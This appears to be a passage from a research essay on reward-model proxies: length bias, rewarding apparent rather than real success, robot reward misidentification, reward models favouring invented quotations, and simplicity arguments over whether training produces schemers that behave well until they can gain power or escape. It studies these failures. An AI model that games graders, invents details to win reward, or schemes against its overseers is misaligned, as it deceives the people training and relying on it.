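Length and apparent success also differ in how well they predict the training signal. Length only weakly predicts the labels in most preference data, so a model that could judge quality well would do better by relying on quality. But graders can reward only what they notice, so apparent success predicts their rewards at least as well as actual success does. Even a model that could judge both perfectly would earn more reward by following apparent success. Better models may therefore rely less on length without relying less on apparent success.

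A commenter on Thornley and colleagues' post raised this problem. Suppose that how good a response looks at a glance correlates at 0.8 with how good it is, and that the labels record only the first impression. If both measures are normally distributed, the response that looks better is better in about 80% of pairs. A model trained on these labels should put nearly all its weight on first impressions, because nothing else predicts the labels as well.

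Tie training could correct this if developers had pairs of responses that were equally good but didn't look it, but to find such pairs they would need to know how good the responses really were. The commenter supposed that they could instead use a more careful judgement that had a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, which would identify the better response in about 90% of pairs. Training on responses that careful judges rate equally would make the model rely less on first impressions. But it wouldn't correct the careful judges' own mistakes, many of which the commenter expected quick judges to make too. The reply agreed that tie training can't make a model more accurate than the best judgement available.

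A proxy that predicts the labels almost perfectly could also weaken the training signal for quality much more than length does. If apparent success matched the label in 99% of pairs, and a model learned to predict the labels from it with 99% confidence, the average gradient weight would fall from 0.5 to about 0.02, a loss of 96%. The loss from length in Singhal and colleagues' datasets was 1% to 7%. However, a model may not learn apparent success first, because predicting a grader's impression requires some knowledge of what the grader checks, while measuring length only requires counting. A model might learn to do a task properly before it learns which mistakes the grader will miss.

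*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a learned reward predicted preferences almost perfectly. The researchers trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 pairs of recorded movements, using a known formula for the true reward to label the better movement in each pair. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

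| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. It should have used the distance between them, which rises again after that point. The learned reward therefore encouraged the robot to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

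In the reaching task, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward. The policy learned to spin the robot's arm very fast, at speeds the training examples hadn't covered. The learned reward gave this policy an average score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the two policies scored −42.7 and −5.6. So even a weakly predictive cue can make a policy perform much worse if the policy can push that cue far beyond its usual range.

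Tien and colleagues also tested what made the problem better or worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was also relevant to the task. For scratching, the reward model's inputs contained enough information to determine whether the robot had scratched the itch, but the model couldn't learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. This resembles a language reward model that receives the whole response but can't determine whether it is correct.

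In one respect, the robot experiments resemble the case of apparent success more than the case of length, because the learned reward passed an ordinary accuracy test almost perfectly. But the failure didn't depend on a grader who could be fooled, since the labels followed the true reward. The reward models were also small networks with no pretraining. The experiments show how a policy can exploit a correlate of the true reward, but they don't test whether a model would learn to deceive a judge.

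### Proxies that are harder to find

Length bias was easy to find because researchers can measure length by counting words. Other proxies are less obvious. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had also learned to favour agreement with the user and the styles of particular language models. A better reward model may measure quality more accurately and so rely less on length, but it may also pick up proxies that a weaker model would miss.

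Small reward models can pick up subtle proxies too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of five. They compared the probability the model gave to the user's choice in the two conditions, then used features of the responses to predict the results.

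In one dataset of responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of the reward model's preferences was which model had written each response. The reward model never saw the models' names, so it must have picked up differences in how they wrote. It did much worse on unfamiliar pairs in which the user had chosen a response from one of the less popular models. Some of this preference is reasonable, since users tended to favour the same models. But a reward model that relies on the usual quality of a model's responses will misjudge an unusually good response from a weak model. Repeating the experiment with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

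Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for proxies without deciding in advance what to look for. A language model read sampled responses with their reward scores and suggested features that might raise the scores. Other language models then rewrote responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The researchers counted a feature as a bias if the reward model favoured it on average and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and repeated the test.

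They applied this method to a leading Skywork reward model and tested 17 candidate biases on new prompts. Ten held up for both the reward model and the judge. In one of the stranger findings, the reward model often favoured responses with extra spaces between words. The search found this after a typo in one sampled response led to tests of other typographical features.

Another finding is closer to a case of rewarding apparent success. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that included an invented quotation from an official. In a more general follow-up test, invented details raised the score by an average of 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the judge favoured the responses with invented details only 16% of the time.

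The search could find this bias because the judge could identify the invented details as undesirable. If the judge had favoured them too, it would have agreed with the reward model, and the method would have counted no bias. The method can find proxies that nobody had thought of, but only if the judge can identify them as undesirable.

### Which notion of simplicity would favour a bad goal?

Another argument about goals starts from simplicity. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks whether training might produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, so if training favours simple goals, it could end up with the simplest of a very large set. A system that does well because it wants what its developers intended needs a much more specific goal, which may be more complex.

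Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple". The first is the length of the program needed to reproduce what the network does. The second is the number of parameters the network uses to do it. The third just means "more likely before training", so it can't explain why anything is likely. Carlsmith finds the second most useful, because a simpler goal would leave more parameters free for earning reward.

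The saving looks small, however. A schemer still has to understand honesty to imitate it, so its simpler goal doesn't remove the need to represent the concept. The saving comes only from directing behaviour towards one concept instead of another. If a network has 2^50 concepts and gives each a code, the codes need at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, an average goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest one, in a model that may have a trillion.

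Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training favours simplicity. As a saving in parameters, it is negligible. But if each extra bit halved a goal's prior probability, 50 extra bits would make the goal about 10^15 times less likely. Carlsmith doubts that the path a network takes during training has no effect on the goal it reaches. He points out that if it had none, a system trained to collect gold coins might, oddly, end up trying to maximise hydrogen because hydrogen was the easiest thing to specify.

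Length bias can't show whether training would favor a schemer. A rule that prefers the longer answer makes many errors, so the labels count against it. On WebGPT, it makes more errors than the trained reward model, and correcting the extra ones would take several hundred bits. That would hide a 50-bit difference in the information needed to state the two rules. A schemer would give the right answers in training, so the labels wouldn't count against it. Only the number of bits needed to state the goal, or some other tendency of training, could then decide the outcome.

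Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also appeals to simplicity, but as a reason to expect systems that seek reward itself. It argues that reward is a simple goal and that a system can seek it without extra reasoning about how to achieve something else. This goal is closer to apparent success, although length bias again shows little about how a network would represent it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the simplicity argument for scheming. They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient code, it is only another word for "likely", so intuitions about which goals sound simple prove nothing. They also argue that the same reasoning would predict that training favours memorisation, because a network that memorises its training data could do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the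 same answer. In practice, networks usually generalise.

One reply in the discussion below their essay is that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so counting settings instead of functions would correctly predict that networks generalise. This answers the parallel argument, but it doesn't show that schemers correspond to more settings. Someone would still have to show which goals are simple for a real network.

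Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes. A schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on seeing a subtle sign that it could escape, so this tendency should make scheming less likely. The argument resembles the low-sensitivity explanation for length bias, and hedging poses a problem for both, because reward models can learn to respond sharply to a few words of doubt, perhaps because the labels rewarded direct answers. This evidence weakens their argument but doesn't refute it, since training might not similarly reward reacting to a real chance to escape.

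One commenter who found their general point persuasive cited an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Singhal and colleagues' preference data contained a far larger share of examples in which the longer response wasn't preferred, yet their reward models still followed length. This may be because a reward model often can't tell which response is better, while the agent could see the coin, and because preference labels are noisier than the game's exact reward.

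To correct for apparent success in the same way, developers would train on pairs in which the better work looks less successful. Thornley and colleagues consider this approach and note that developers can use it only for proxies they can name and measure. Developers would also need a judge who could tell that the less impressive work was better.
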